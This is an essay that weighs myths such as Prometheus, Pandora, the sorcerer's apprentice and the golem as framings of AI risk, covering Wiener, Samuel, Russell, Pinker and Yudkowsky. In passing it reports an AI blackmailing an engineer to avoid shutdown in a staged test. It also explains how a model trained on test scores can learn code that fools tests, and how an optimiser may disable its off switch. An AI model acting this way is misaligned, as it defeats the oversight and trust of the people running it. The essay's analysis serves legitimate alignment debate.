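# Promethean framings of artificial intelligence and how realistic they are

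## The Prometheus story and the other tales told about AI

A Promethean framing of artificial intelligence (AI) describes it as a great power that may escape or harm the people who made it. The name comes from Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods, gave it to human beings and suffered for it. Journalists, researchers and company heads make roughly the same point with Pandora's box, the genie in the bottle, the sorcerer's apprentice, the golem and Frankenstein's monster. Some people think these comparisons describe a real technical problem. Others think they express an old fear of machines, or serve as free advertising for the companies that sell the technology. The popular versions of the stories differ greatly from the originals, so it helps to know the originals before judging the comparisons.

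Most of the current argument about AI concerns language models, which companies train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions improve, and further training steers it towards answers that people find useful. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line, so the makers (the people and companies that design, train, test and release a system) learn a good deal of what it will do by trying it. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions with tools over many steps. Software gives the model a goal, the model writes out a step such as opening a web page or running a program, and the software performs the step and returns the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. A chatbot's bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it, but an agent with the right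 passwords can carry out a bad plan by itself.

### Prometheus in the Greek sources

The oldest surviving account of the Prometheus story is in Hesiod's *Theogony*, from around 700 BC. Prometheus carves an ox for gods and men and tries to cheat Zeus, the king of the gods, by covering the bones with shining fat and hiding the good meat under the stomach. Zeus sees the trick but takes the bones anyway, and in his anger he withholds fire from mortals. Prometheus steals it for them in a hollow fennel stalk. As punishment, Zeus has him chained, drives a shaft through his middle and sends an eagle to eat his liver each day. The liver grows back each night, until the hero Heracles kills the eagle with Zeus's consent.

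Zeus punishes human beings too. In Hesiod's *Theogony*, he has the smith god Hephaestus shape a woman out of earth, whom Hesiod calls the price of fire. The punishment in that poem is womankind as such, a point that modern retellings drop. *Works and Days* names the woman Pandora and tells the rest of her story. Zeus warns Prometheus that the stolen fire will be "a great plague to you yourself and to men that shall be". The gods give Pandora beauty, speech and a deceitful nature, and Hermes delivers her to Prometheus's brother, Epimetheus. Prometheus had told him never to accept a present from Zeus, but Epimetheus forgets and understands only after he has taken her. Pandora lifts the lid of a great jar, sickness and trouble scatter over the earth, and only Hope stays behind under the rim. Nobody in Hesiod forbids her to open the jar; that prohibition was added later. The jar also later became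 a box, a change scholars usually trace to a mistake by Erasmus in the sixteenth century.

The tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, which Herbert Weir Smyth translated in 1926, gives the gift of fire far more importance. It is traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, though modern scholars usually assign it to an unknown playwright. In the play, Zeus has just seized power and means to wipe out the human race and start again, and Prometheus alone opposes him. Prometheus calls fire a teacher "in every art". He says that before he came, people lived underground like ants and could not read the seasons. He taught them to build houses, count, write, harness animals, sail, mix medicines, read omens and work metal. People who compare AI to fire have this version in mind, in which one power leads to others. In *‘Artificial intelligence’ myths have existed for centuries*, Michael Falk (2025) interprets the gift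 as intelligence itself. He therefore calls Prometheus the most relevant myth for AI, though he doubts that the products now on sale are intelligent in the human sense.

Fire burns nobody in any of these versions. Zeus decides on the punishment and other gods carry it out. Hephaestus, who has to rivet Prometheus to the rock, curses his own craft, and Power, who oversees the job, replies that the craft is in no way to blame. Prometheus claims to know everything that is coming and says that he erred of his own will, although he admits that he had not expected so harsh a sentence. The Argentine computer forensics expert Antonio L. Martínez builds his Perfil column *Lo que Prometeo no se imaginó* (28 October 2026) on the same detail, pointing out that Zeus, on discovering the theft, goes after Prometheus rather than the fire.

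In the Greek story, the giver suffers and nobody takes back the gift, but no invention turns on its inventor. In one ancient strand of the myth, Prometheus also makes living beings. In the handbook of myths attributed to Apollodorus (published in Greek and English by Alpheios), he moulds men out of water and earth before giving them fire, but they do him no harm.

The idea that a creation may destroy its maker comes largely from later tales, above all Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818). Victor Frankenstein assembles a body, brings it to life and runs away from it in disgust. The creature, alone and hated by everyone it meets, kills Victor's brother, his closest friend and his bride, and Victor dies after chasing it into the Arctic. Readers still dispute whether his fault lay in making the creature or in deserting it. People who call AI "Promethean" to mean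 that it may destroy its makers are thinking of Shelley's subtitle more than of Hesiod.

### Mayor's reading of Pandora

Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science who wrote *Gods and Robots*, thinks the Greeks had ideas about artificial beings, but that people look for those ideas in the wrong part of the Prometheus story. Her 2018 essay for the World Economic Forum, *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI*, presents Pandora as the relevant figure because she was "made, not born". Hephaestus builds her to Zeus's specification, and Zeus sends her out for the sole purpose of getting into a human household and opening the jar. In Mayor's account, the curious girl who recoils from what she has let out is a modern invention.

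Mayor then uses the two brothers, Prometheus ("foresight") and Epimetheus ("hindsight"), to represent attitudes to AI. Today's Prometheans, in her account, are people such as Stephen Hawking who worried in advance about what AI might do, while the Epimetheans are optimists such as Mark Zuckerberg who expect to sort out problems as they come. She also argues that hope, for the Greeks, often stood for wishful thinking. Her use of "Promethean" reverses a common one, since the word elsewhere tends to mean bold or reckless, and readers of an article about AI have to check which sense applies.

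Hesiod supports the claim that Pandora is a manufactured being, though the vocabulary of androids and programming is Mayor's own. A more serious mismatch is that Pandora works exactly as intended. Zeus had her made to hurt mankind, and she did, whereas a company that loses control of its product gets a result it didn't want. The story best fits the case of someone who accepts a sabotaged gift from a hostile party, and the person who should have known better is Epimetheus, the recipient. Mayor does raise that sort of danger when she mentions terrorists and tyrants who might deploy AI. Her other worry, that the workings of AI systems would soon be opaque even to their creators, has no counterpart in the myth, because Zeus knows exactly what is in the jar.

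### Gift tales, wish tales and creature tales

This report sorts the Prometheus story and the other tales into three kinds, based on what goes wrong in them. The classification is its own, and folklorists have others that better suit their purposes. In a gift tale, such as the story of Prometheus or Pandora, someone hands over a power that nobody can take back.

In a wish tale, someone gives a command and gets exactly what they literally asked for, with ruinous results. In Ovid's telling, King Midas asks the god Bacchus to make everything he touches turn to gold, then finds he cannot eat because his food turns to gold too. Bacchus lets him wash the power off in a river. (The daughter who turns to gold is a nineteenth-century addition.) In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is out, but forgets the word that stops it. He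 splits the broom with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water until the master returns and stops them with a spell.

W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902) is grimmer. A couple use a charmed paw to wish for two hundred pounds. Machinery at work then kills their son, and his employer pays them that sum. The mother insists that the father wish their son alive again. He does, something knocks at the door, and he uses the last wish to send it away.

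The genie in modern jokes belongs in this group because it grants three wishes with malicious literalness. The phrase "the genie is out of the bottle" goes back to a different genie, in the *Thousand and One Nights*. In that story, a fisherman frees a spirit from a sealed jar and learns that it intends to kill him. The phrase is a poor metaphor for something irreversible, because the fisherman tricks the spirit into climbing back in.

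Falk tells a medieval story that works the same way and is the closest of all the tales to a chatbot. According to the twelfth-century historian William of Malmesbury, the scholar Gerbert of Aurillac, later Pope Sylvester II, built a bronze head that answered yes or no. Gerbert asked whether he would die before he sang mass in Jerusalem, and the head said no. He thought this meant the city, so he stayed out of the Holy Land. But the answer also held for a Roman church that people called Jerusalem, and after singing mass there he fell ill and died.

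In a creature tale, such as *Frankenstein*, a made being acts on its own against its maker. In the legend of the golem of Prague, Rabbi Judah Loew shapes a servant out of clay and brings it to life with a holy name, which he takes out before each Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, the golem runs wild, and he has to remove the name to stop it. Storytellers attached the legend to Loew long after his death in 1609. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is set in a factory that sells artificial workers to every country. The robots revolt and kill all of humanity except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

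| Tale | Kind | What someone makes or gives | What goes wrong | Who suffers | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Gift | Fire, and with it every craft | Zeus punishes the theft | Prometheus and, through Pandora, humanity | Zeus's consent, or no theft |
| Pandora | Gift | A woman and a jar of evils | She opens the jar, as Zeus intends | Humanity | A refusal by Epimetheus |
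| Midas | Wish | A golden touch | It works on food as well | Midas | A narrower wish |
| Goethe's apprentice | Wish | A broom that fetches water | He forgets how to stop it | The apprentice and his master's house | Knowing the stopping word, or waiting for the master |
| The genie of the jokes | Wish | Three wishes | It follows the words and ignores the intention | The person who wishes | Better wording, or a closed bottle |
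| The monkey's paw | Wish | Three wishes | The money comes as compensation for a death | A couple and their son | Leaving the paw in the fire where its last owner threw it |
| The golem of Prague | Creature | A clay servant | The rabbi forgets to switch it off | The town | Removing the name on time |
| *Frankenstein* | Creature | A living being | Its maker deserts it and it takes revenge | Victor, his family and friends, and the creature | In dispute: care for it, or never making it |
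| *R.U.R.* | Creature | Artificial workers | They revolt | Almost everyone alive | Ending production before the robots outnumbered people |

The last column shows how the choice of tale matters in practice. Someone who thinks of AI as stolen fire will worry about the moment of release, since any action after that comes too late. The broom draws attention to how people word instructions and whether they can interrupt a machine that is following them. Čapek's factory, and Shelley's laboratory on some readings, raise the question of whether to build AI at all. These concerns lead to different policies, so a writer who switches stories may change the proposed remedy without noticing.

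### The tales in use, 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the plainest recent example of the Promethean framing. *Sam Altman Thinks He's the Prometheus of Silicon Valley* (Yildirim, 5 October 2026) reports that *Vanity Fair* asked him how he would like history to remember him. He hoped that AI would count as something "people were given", and compared it to fire or electricity. When the interviewer remarked that this was Prometheus, Altman said it was "closer to that than other things you could come up with". In a Polish account, *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (Spider's Web, 2026), he simply repeats the name.

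Altman's version is also about a gift, but it reverses the moral, so the villain is whoever wants to keep the fire on Olympus. He complained to the magazine about people in Silicon Valley who thought that only a "small priesthood" should have access to AI. This is a fair use of *Prometheus Bound*, where Zeus is a tyrant and Prometheus steals fire out of pity. Spider's Web reports that Altman also described an accident in which AI slips out of control and society cannot stop it, and that he gave this risk as the reason OpenAI had not released its model Astra 6.1 in the form it had planned. Yildirim quotes him as willing to accept "fairly severe cyber incidents" from open models, which anyone can download and run. Such a model is exactly like stolen fire in only one respect, which is that nobody can take back the copies once people have them.

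A *Winnipeg Free Press* column of 23 September 2026 used the same family of myths to opposite effect. In *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, Pam Frampton (2026) recounts how Zeus gave Pandora a box and ordered her never to open it, but she could not contain her curiosity. Frampton finds this surprisingly like humanity's dealings with AI. The comparison works as a rebuke because the order puts the blame on people who disobeyed clear instructions. Hesiod's version has no such order, but it does include a warning to Epimetheus against accepting the gift. That warning would arguably have served Frampton better, since she wants the public to listen to AI's creators before the technology fully escapes.

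Writing about AI often mixes different kinds of tale. *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2025 opinion piece in the California Tech, the student newspaper of the California Institute of Technology, calls AI the Promethean fire of today and describes it as neutral until people decide what to do with it. The same article mentions an AI system that blackmailed a programmer to avoid being shut down (in a staged test with a fictional engineer) and speaks of creator and creature. Fire does not resist being put out, so the article has moved from a tale about a gift that people misuse to one about a creature that resists them, but it treats the two as one idea.

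### Five claims

It is easier to see what is at stake in such passages if one takes the framing apart. Someone who describes AI in Promethean terms may be making any or all of five claims:

1. AI is very powerful.
2. Its makers cannot fully foresee or direct what it does.
3. Nobody can stop or recall it.
4. The harm is the machine's own doing.
5. The harm falls on its makers.

The old stories already contain some of the five claims without the others. Prometheus hands over something powerful that nobody takes back, and suffers for it, but he foresees a great deal and the fire works as intended. Goethe's broom is much less powerful. The apprentice cannot control it, but it does only what he told it to do, and his master stops it at once. The golem stops when the rabbi removes the name. Of the tales in the table, only *R.U.R.* clearly contains all five claims. *Frankenstein* comes close, but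 for most of the book Victor's creature threatens a family rather than a species.

For AI too, each of these claims can be true without the others. A system could be enormously capable and still do what its makers ask, in which case the danger lies in what they ask. A weak system can be unpredictable, as when early chatbots invented court cases after lawyers asked them for precedents. The truth of the third claim, that nobody can recall the technology, depends heavily on where the copies of a model are. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall an equally capable one that it has published for download.

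The fourth claim is the hardest to judge. If a swindler has a language model write his letters, the model follows his instructions and he does the harm. If an agent breaks into a computer that no one told it to touch, the answer is less obvious, because somebody still chose its goal, trained it and gave it the tools. As for the fifth claim, much of the harm that people attribute to AI does not fall on its makers. The California Tech mentions a company's hiring system that rejected applicants whose résumés contained the phrase "Women's Chess Club". Those applicants had not built or stolen anything, so no Greek punishment for overreaching fits them, and a writer looking for an inventor's downfall will probably overlook them.

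Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. A test result showing that a model is more capable supports the first claim but doesn't show whether anyone can switch the model off. An agent that ignores its instructions is relevant to the second claim, but it may still be easy to stop.

### Illustration, argument and forecast

People also use the tales with different degrees of commitment. The least committed use is illustration. An engineer explains that an instruction to fetch water leaves out when to stop, and mentions the broom from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to help the listener remember. The engineer's point would be just as sound without the broom. In the mid-twentieth century Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used several tales about wishes to make a similar engineering point about automatic machines.

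Some arguments use the tale to reason that because AI resembles the thing in the story, and that thing ended in disaster, AI probably will too. The strength of this reasoning depends on whether AI shares the features that caused the disaster. Frampton's comparison requires that people were clearly warned and could have left the danger alone. Mayor concludes that foresight is a better guide than hope. She may well be right, but the Pandora story cannot establish it. Her support comes from the material she adds about opaque systems and hostile users, which a sceptic could dispute while accepting her entire reading of Hesiod.

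Another problem with using stories as evidence is that the writer chooses the ending. Jacobs could have let his couple win their two hundred pounds in a raffle. A fictional disaster shows that a sequence of events is imaginable, and at best it suggests a mechanism worth looking for in real machines. It cannot show how often the mechanism operates, since no one has collected the cases in which the wish turned out fine. Falk's use of the myth avoids this problem. He suggests that investors believe in AI so readily because the Prometheus story is deep in their imaginations, which could be tested by studying investors.

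A forecast treats the ending of the tale as a prediction about AI. Perfil printed one above Martínez's column, saying that whatever kind of transaction AI may be, some eagle will eat our liver. It gives no date and names no particular harm, so it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove him wrong. A 2017 open letter against autonomous weapons, quoted in the World Economic Forum essay, warns, "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." This is a somewhat better forecast because it concerns a definite technology and states a condition. To check it, one would still have to decide what counts as opening the box, how difficult closing it would have to be, and by when.

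## The view that the tales describe a real problem of control

The people who take the wish tales most seriously as a guide to AI think a machine can carry out its instructions exactly and still ruin whoever gave them. They think a checkers program or a little arithmetic is enough to explain why. Most of them do not think the tales prove anything, and they use the broom and the monkey's paw as examples because everyone already knows them.

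Norbert Wiener gave the classic version of this view in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from an opinion that Wiener attributes to the man in the street, that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of them that somebody has not put in. Wiener rejected both this opinion and the conclusion people often draw from it, that a machine must always remain under human control and that its owners can step in whenever they like.

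### Wiener's argument from checkers

Wiener's evidence came from machines that play checkers, in particular a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores every legal move. It counts such things as squares commanded, mobility and pieces, multiplies each count by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. Anyone who finds a trick that beats it can use that trick every time. A learning machine also reviews the record of earlier games and changes the weights so that the kinds of position that appeared in wins score higher. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener imagines the weights for command, mobility and pieces changing from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2.

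Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours of play, these machines could beat the people who had programmed them. He says they had therefore escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers, which overstates what losing at checkers shows. He also admits in the book that Samuel was no expert, and that Samuel could beat the program once he had learned and practised a little more. Still, Samuel could not foresee the program's moves even though he had written all of it, including the rule for changing the weights. If he could have, he would have won easily.

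Wiener also accepts that people may in principle be able to understand anything they build, but he doubts that they can always do so before the machine has finished its task. A full explanation might take years, and by then criticism would come too late to prevent any harm. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner, as long as it acts faster. Wiener compares the problem to a driver who sees a wall but reacts too late to stop the car.

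This is why Wiener thinks an off switch is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have working muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. A person with a hand on the switch is in much the same position if he can't tell what the machine is doing. Wiener applies this to Goethe's apprentice, who might have drowned if he had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

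Nothing in this factory stops its owner from using the switch, which works the whole time, but he doesn't know that he needs it. One might answer that the problem is his failure to check his own warehouse for six months and has little to do with automation. That seems right when the product is bottles.

The argument is more worrying when applied to nuclear war, where Wiener thought that learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, whose designers decide what counts as winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that destroys the country, leaving no chance to correct the rules.

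Wiener says that if people use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that they cannot usefully interfere, they had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. His warning depends on both a bad purpose and people's inability to interfere, since a bad purpose in a slow machine that anyone can correct is only a nuisance.

He has another argument, about slavery, that I find much weaker in the sources' own terms than the rest.

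Wiener says that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that the two do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he argues, must often have dominated his duller Roman owner. Unlike a checkers program, however, a slave has interests of his own before anyone buys him. Wiener has moved from a wish tale to a creature tale, and his bottle factory example works without the comparison to slaves.

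### Literal-minded magic

Wiener had been using the wish tales for at least a decade by then. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, which is sceptical of his predictions, he cited genies in bottles in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* that the editor turned down. He wrote there that machines will do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". Similarly, he explains in *God and Golem, Inc.* that magic is dangerous because it grants requests literally, regardless of what the person meant or should have said. The parents in *The Monkey's Paw* ask for £200 without adding that their son must live. A general makes the same omission if he sets a machine to win a war game without including his own side's survival in the definition of victory.

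The tales fit this reading unevenly. Wiener's 1960 list of literal-minded magic includes the genie of the *Thousand and One Nights*, which intends to kill the fisherman and has been given no instruction that it could misread. The monkey's paw is also a doubtful example. In Jacobs's story, a holy man put the spell on it to show that people who defy fate will regret it, so the wishes are supposed to go wrong. A family could receive £200 in many ways, most of which involve no deaths. A spiteful charm would choose a fatal one, but a machine has no spite, and Wiener doesn't really explain why it would grant the wish in a terrible way when a harmless one would do.

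Wiener is better on remedies. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and changing course, and he wants them to still be able to do this when a machine does the work. He says he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He accepts "failsafe" devices, such as a pump that empties itself when it breaks down so that it won't explode, but only against dangers that engineers have already recognised. He proposes that a translation machine offer several versions of each sentence and an expert choose between them, and he wants doctors to keep the same role in diagnosis.

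Wiener blames "gadget worshipers" rather than the machine. These are people who like a subordinate that never talks back, and who are glad to hand a dangerous decision to a device so that nobody can hold them responsible for it. The science writer Samuel Arbesman presents the book as an early discussion of what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want and intend. That description is fair, although much of the book is about people who would rather avoid working out what they want.

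### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose program had supplied the evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

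Ada Lovelace had said something similar in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* later used her phrase in arguing that computers cannot think.

Samuel is right that a program has no will like a genie's, and he had some reason to insist on this, since journalists were inclined to conflate the tales. Burck's (1964) *Fortune* feature, *Will the computer outwit man?*, cited both the apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as examples of the fear that man-made devices will overwhelm their makers. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either. The trouble there comes from what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions, because the program correctly derives a plan for endless bottles from the goal its owner gave it.

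Samuel and Wiener used "put in" differently. Samuel meant that every step follows from what the programmer wrote. Wiener grants this in *God and Golem, Inc.* but answers that the programmer need not have foreseen where the steps would lead. Both claims were true of Samuel's checkers program. Samuel's sense applies only loosely to modern language models, since much of what goes into them is text that no programmer wrote, though it would still be odd to call the result magic.

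Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. Yet he endorsed Wiener's remark in that paper that machines threaten humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In doing so he accepted most of the wish tale, though he still rejected the idea that the computer deserves the blame.

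### The King Midas problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave an explanation that the story of the monkey's paw lacks. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may greatly dislike the solution. Russell says this is essentially the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, and he has since called it the King Midas problem.

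Suppose, for example, that a factory has 100 units of labour to divide between making bottles, *b*, and maintenance, *m*, so that *b* + *m* = 100. The value of a plan to the owner is *b* × *m*, because neither bottles nor a working factory is any use to him without the other. He tells the machine only to maximise *b*. This is a misspecified objective, meaning a goal that leaves out part of what the makers want. The plan's value depends on two variables, so *n* is 2, and the objective includes only one of them, so *k* is 1.

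| Bottles (*b*) | Maintenance (*m*) | Machine's score (*b*) | True value (*b* × *m*) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The machine chooses 100 units of bottles and 0 of maintenance, which is worth nothing, when 50 of each would have been worth 2,500. The plan with the highest score has the least maintenance only because every unit of maintenance could have gone into bottles. If maintenance had a separate budget, the machine would gain nothing by cutting it, which is one reason Russell says "often" and not "always".

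The table also shows how testing can miss such a mistake. Up to 50 bottles, the machine's score and the true value rise together, so an owner who tests a machine that can manage only 50 will be pleased with it. The same instruction becomes ruinous when given to a more capable machine. Wiener had this in mind when he wrote that people's lack of power had so far protected them from the full effects of their folly.

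The obvious fix, mentioning maintenance in the instruction, doesn't help much if it is done carelessly. If the machine maximises *b* + ½*m*, it gains one point and loses half a point for each unit it moves from maintenance to bottles, so it still puts all 100 units into bottles. If it maximises *b* + 2*m*, it puts everything into maintenance and makes no bottles, which is also worth nothing. A rule that maintenance must be at least 20 works better. The machine then puts 80 units into bottles and 20 into maintenance, the least the rule permits, for a true value of 1,600.

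*Edge instantiation*, an article on this tendency, uses the example of a machine that maximises the number of smiles. The most smiles fit into the available space if each is as small as possible, so the highest-scoring plan is to make tiny smiling faces that resemble nothing anyone had in mind. The word "smile" is ambiguous, and a search for the highest score tends to lead away from its sensible meanings, because ordinary smiles take up a lot of room. The machine is therefore unlikely to happen on a sensible meaning by chance.

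Real factories are less extreme than this example. Bottle machines break down without maintenance, so a program that maximised the number of bottles made over a whole year would pay for repairs, though only as many as raised the count. It would have no such reason to limit noise for the neighbours or to consider whether anybody wants the bottles. A real system also can't set every variable freely, because it has to work with particular equipment, suppliers and staff, and these may keep it well away from the extremes. The arithmetic shows which way optimisation pushes a system, but how far the system moves depends on how freely it can act.

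Russell adds a second worry, which connects the wish tales to the claim that nobody can stop AI. A capable system will do better at almost any task if it keeps running and acquires more resources. If the factory's owner would switch the machine off after a month, a plan that includes disabling the switch produces more bottles and therefore scores higher, even though nobody gave the machine an instinct for survival. To carry out such a plan, a system must be able to represent its own switch and have some way to reach it, and Samuel's checkers program could do neither.

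### Would a clever machine understand the wish?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), considers several such stories, including one about a machine that keeps the water behind a dam at the right level by flooding a town. He calls them "self-refuting" because they require people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire human brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its owners meant. Pinker says that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends in context are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

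A good objection to the stories as people usually tell them is that a machine that could work out how to turn the world into paper clips could surely also work out that the stationery manager did not want that.

People who hold Russell's view generally agree, but answer that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. The bottle machine could have a perfect model of its owner, and predict both that he would choose 50 and 50 and how angry he would be about 100 and 0. If the program still selects the plan with the most bottles, those predictions don't change its choice, except perhaps by helping it find a plan he won't notice in time. Tax lawyers do something like this. They often understand what a legislature intended better than the legislators do, and they use that knowledge to find the gap between the intention and the text.

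This reply rests on a premise that Pinker himself accepts. Earlier in the same essay, he argues that machines need not seek power, because intelligence is only a means to a goal and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". That seems correct, but by the same reasoning, a very intelligent machine need not want what its owner wants. To conclude that a machine that understands us would do as we meant, Pinker must also assume that engineers will build it so that its understanding of people's intentions determines what it does. Engineers may well manage this, but the two sides disagree about whether engineers can do it reliably.

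Pinker's point about testing holds up better against the reply. In the bottle example, an owner who raises output gradually and monitors the whole factory will see the true value fall from 2,500 to 2,100 as output goes from 50 to 70 bottles, and he can go back. For this to work, he must measure what he cares about and not just the machine's score, and each step must be small enough to undo. These conditions are nearly the reverse of Wiener's conditions for disaster. Much of the disagreement between Pinker and the people he criticises is therefore about how engineers and companies will behave, and neither the algebra nor the tales can settle that.

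### What language models change

Pinker described the AI of 2019 as a set of narrow tools that could not move to problems they had not been set up to solve. That description does not fit language models, but they support his other point, that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. A current model asked to plan for maximum output at a bottle factory will probably bring up demand and upkeep unprompted. The monkey's paw, which grants only the literal words of a wish, is a poor picture of such a system, so the old remedy of wording the wish better matters less.

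Misspecified objectives are still a problem with language models, but much of the problem now arises in training. In Wiener's examples, the owner gives the machine its purpose by stating a goal. A language model acquires much of its purpose when its makers train it to give answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. These scores do not capture everything the makers want. If a model is scored on whether its programs pass a set of tests, code that fools the tests scores as well as code that works. Training rewards such code even if the model could explain that the programmer did not want it.

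Checking which goal a model has learned is also hard. Suppose one model does what its users intend, and another produces whatever its raters will approve. The two give the same answers when the raters can judge the work properly. They differ only when the raters cannot, so a test by the same raters would be least useful in the cases that distinguish the models.

But the makers of language models, unlike Midas, can ask a model to list the side effects of a plan before it acts, and can reward it for following the intent of a request rather than its literal wording. It should be easier to train a system to act on people's intentions if it can already recognise them. Incidents with AI agents are better evidence of how well this works in practice than anything in this argument.

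Reading people's intentions also helps only when they have formed an intention about the matter. Wiener distinguished what people intend from what they *should* have asked for, and a perfect mind reader would deliver only the first. The owner of the bottle factory may never have thought about the river his waste runs into. A system that acted on his intentions would then have no guidance about the river, and would need to ask him or somebody downstream.

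### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that the tales are worthless as evidence. People who discuss AI with him often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat these films rather like historical cases, as a starting point from which to adjust, though few of them think the films are prophecies. Yudkowsky objects that screenwriters pick events because they make a good film, not because they are likely. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but the whole sequence less probable. He also complains that people who borrow someone else's scenario tend to stop thinking up their own.

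This argument counts against his own side as much as against cheerful science fiction, because if *The Terminator* is not a reason to expect disaster, the story of Midas is not one either.

Yudkowsky tells a story himself, however, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, also from 2007. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a specified future more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The building explodes and throws her out. A human rescuer would never consider that plan, so you don't think to rule it out when you make the wish. "No wish is safe," Yudkowsky concludes, if the thing that grants it does not share the values that lead people to discard such plans without noticing.

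He can do this without contradicting himself because the Pump is only an illustration, and the bottle factory would serve equally well. Part of Pinker's objection also doesn't apply to the Pump, since it has no intelligence with which to misunderstand anyone. But a device that can bring about any future at all is far less constrained than a real machine, so "no wish is safe" is a conclusion about Pumps, and applying it to AI requires a separate argument that AI is enough like them.

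The fable of the sparrows that opens the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is an illustration too, though a more loaded one. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, decide that an owl would make life easier, and the flock sets off to find an egg or an abandoned chick. One bird, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. An elder answers that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that they can work on taming afterwards. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how, which is difficult without an owl to practise on, and they worry that the others will return before they have an answer. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

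The fable has no ending, so it isn't a forecast. It explains very effectively what Bostrom thinks people should do first, since anyone can see that the sparrows should learn to tame an owl before they bring one home. But readers already know that owls eat small birds, so the choice of bird assumes, without argument, that a powerful AI would be something like a predator, which Pinker disputes. If the sparrows had looked for a carthorse, which is strong but doesn't hunt birds, they would have needed only some advice on avoiding its hooves. The sparrows' practical problem, that they had no owl to practise on, has also eased since 2014 because researchers now have capable models to study, although the companies that train these models have not waited for researchers to finish working out how to control them.

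## The view that the tales express an old fear of technology

An owl eats sparrows because its ancestors lived by hunting, and no machine has ancestors of that kind. Steven Pinker makes roughly this objection to all these tales, and people who share it think the tales reveal more about human beings than about AI. They argue first that the tales give machines the drives of an animal, and second that disaster stories spread because they are vivid, whether or not the disasters are likely. Their third argument is that people have misread the Prometheus myth, which they say was never a warning about technology. Someone could accept this third argument and still expect AI to end badly.

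### Human drives in machines

In his essay on tech prophecy, Pinker argues that people fear a power-hungry machine because they assume that anything cleverer than humans would treat them as humans have treated others. Humans have tamed or exterminated other animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or destroyed weaker ones. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is a competition, so in people the ability to reason comes with a taste for dominating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker attributes this taste to a circuit in the brain of one species of primate and says that intelligence itself does not require it. The introduction to his essay quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

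Pinker also thinks the stories treat intelligence as a magic potion that can solve any problem. He sees it as a collection of separate skills that each depend on knowledge. Knowledge of the world grows only as fast as someone can test ideas against it. In his view, even a machine that wanted power could do little unless people first gave it control of much of the physical world. He advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with.

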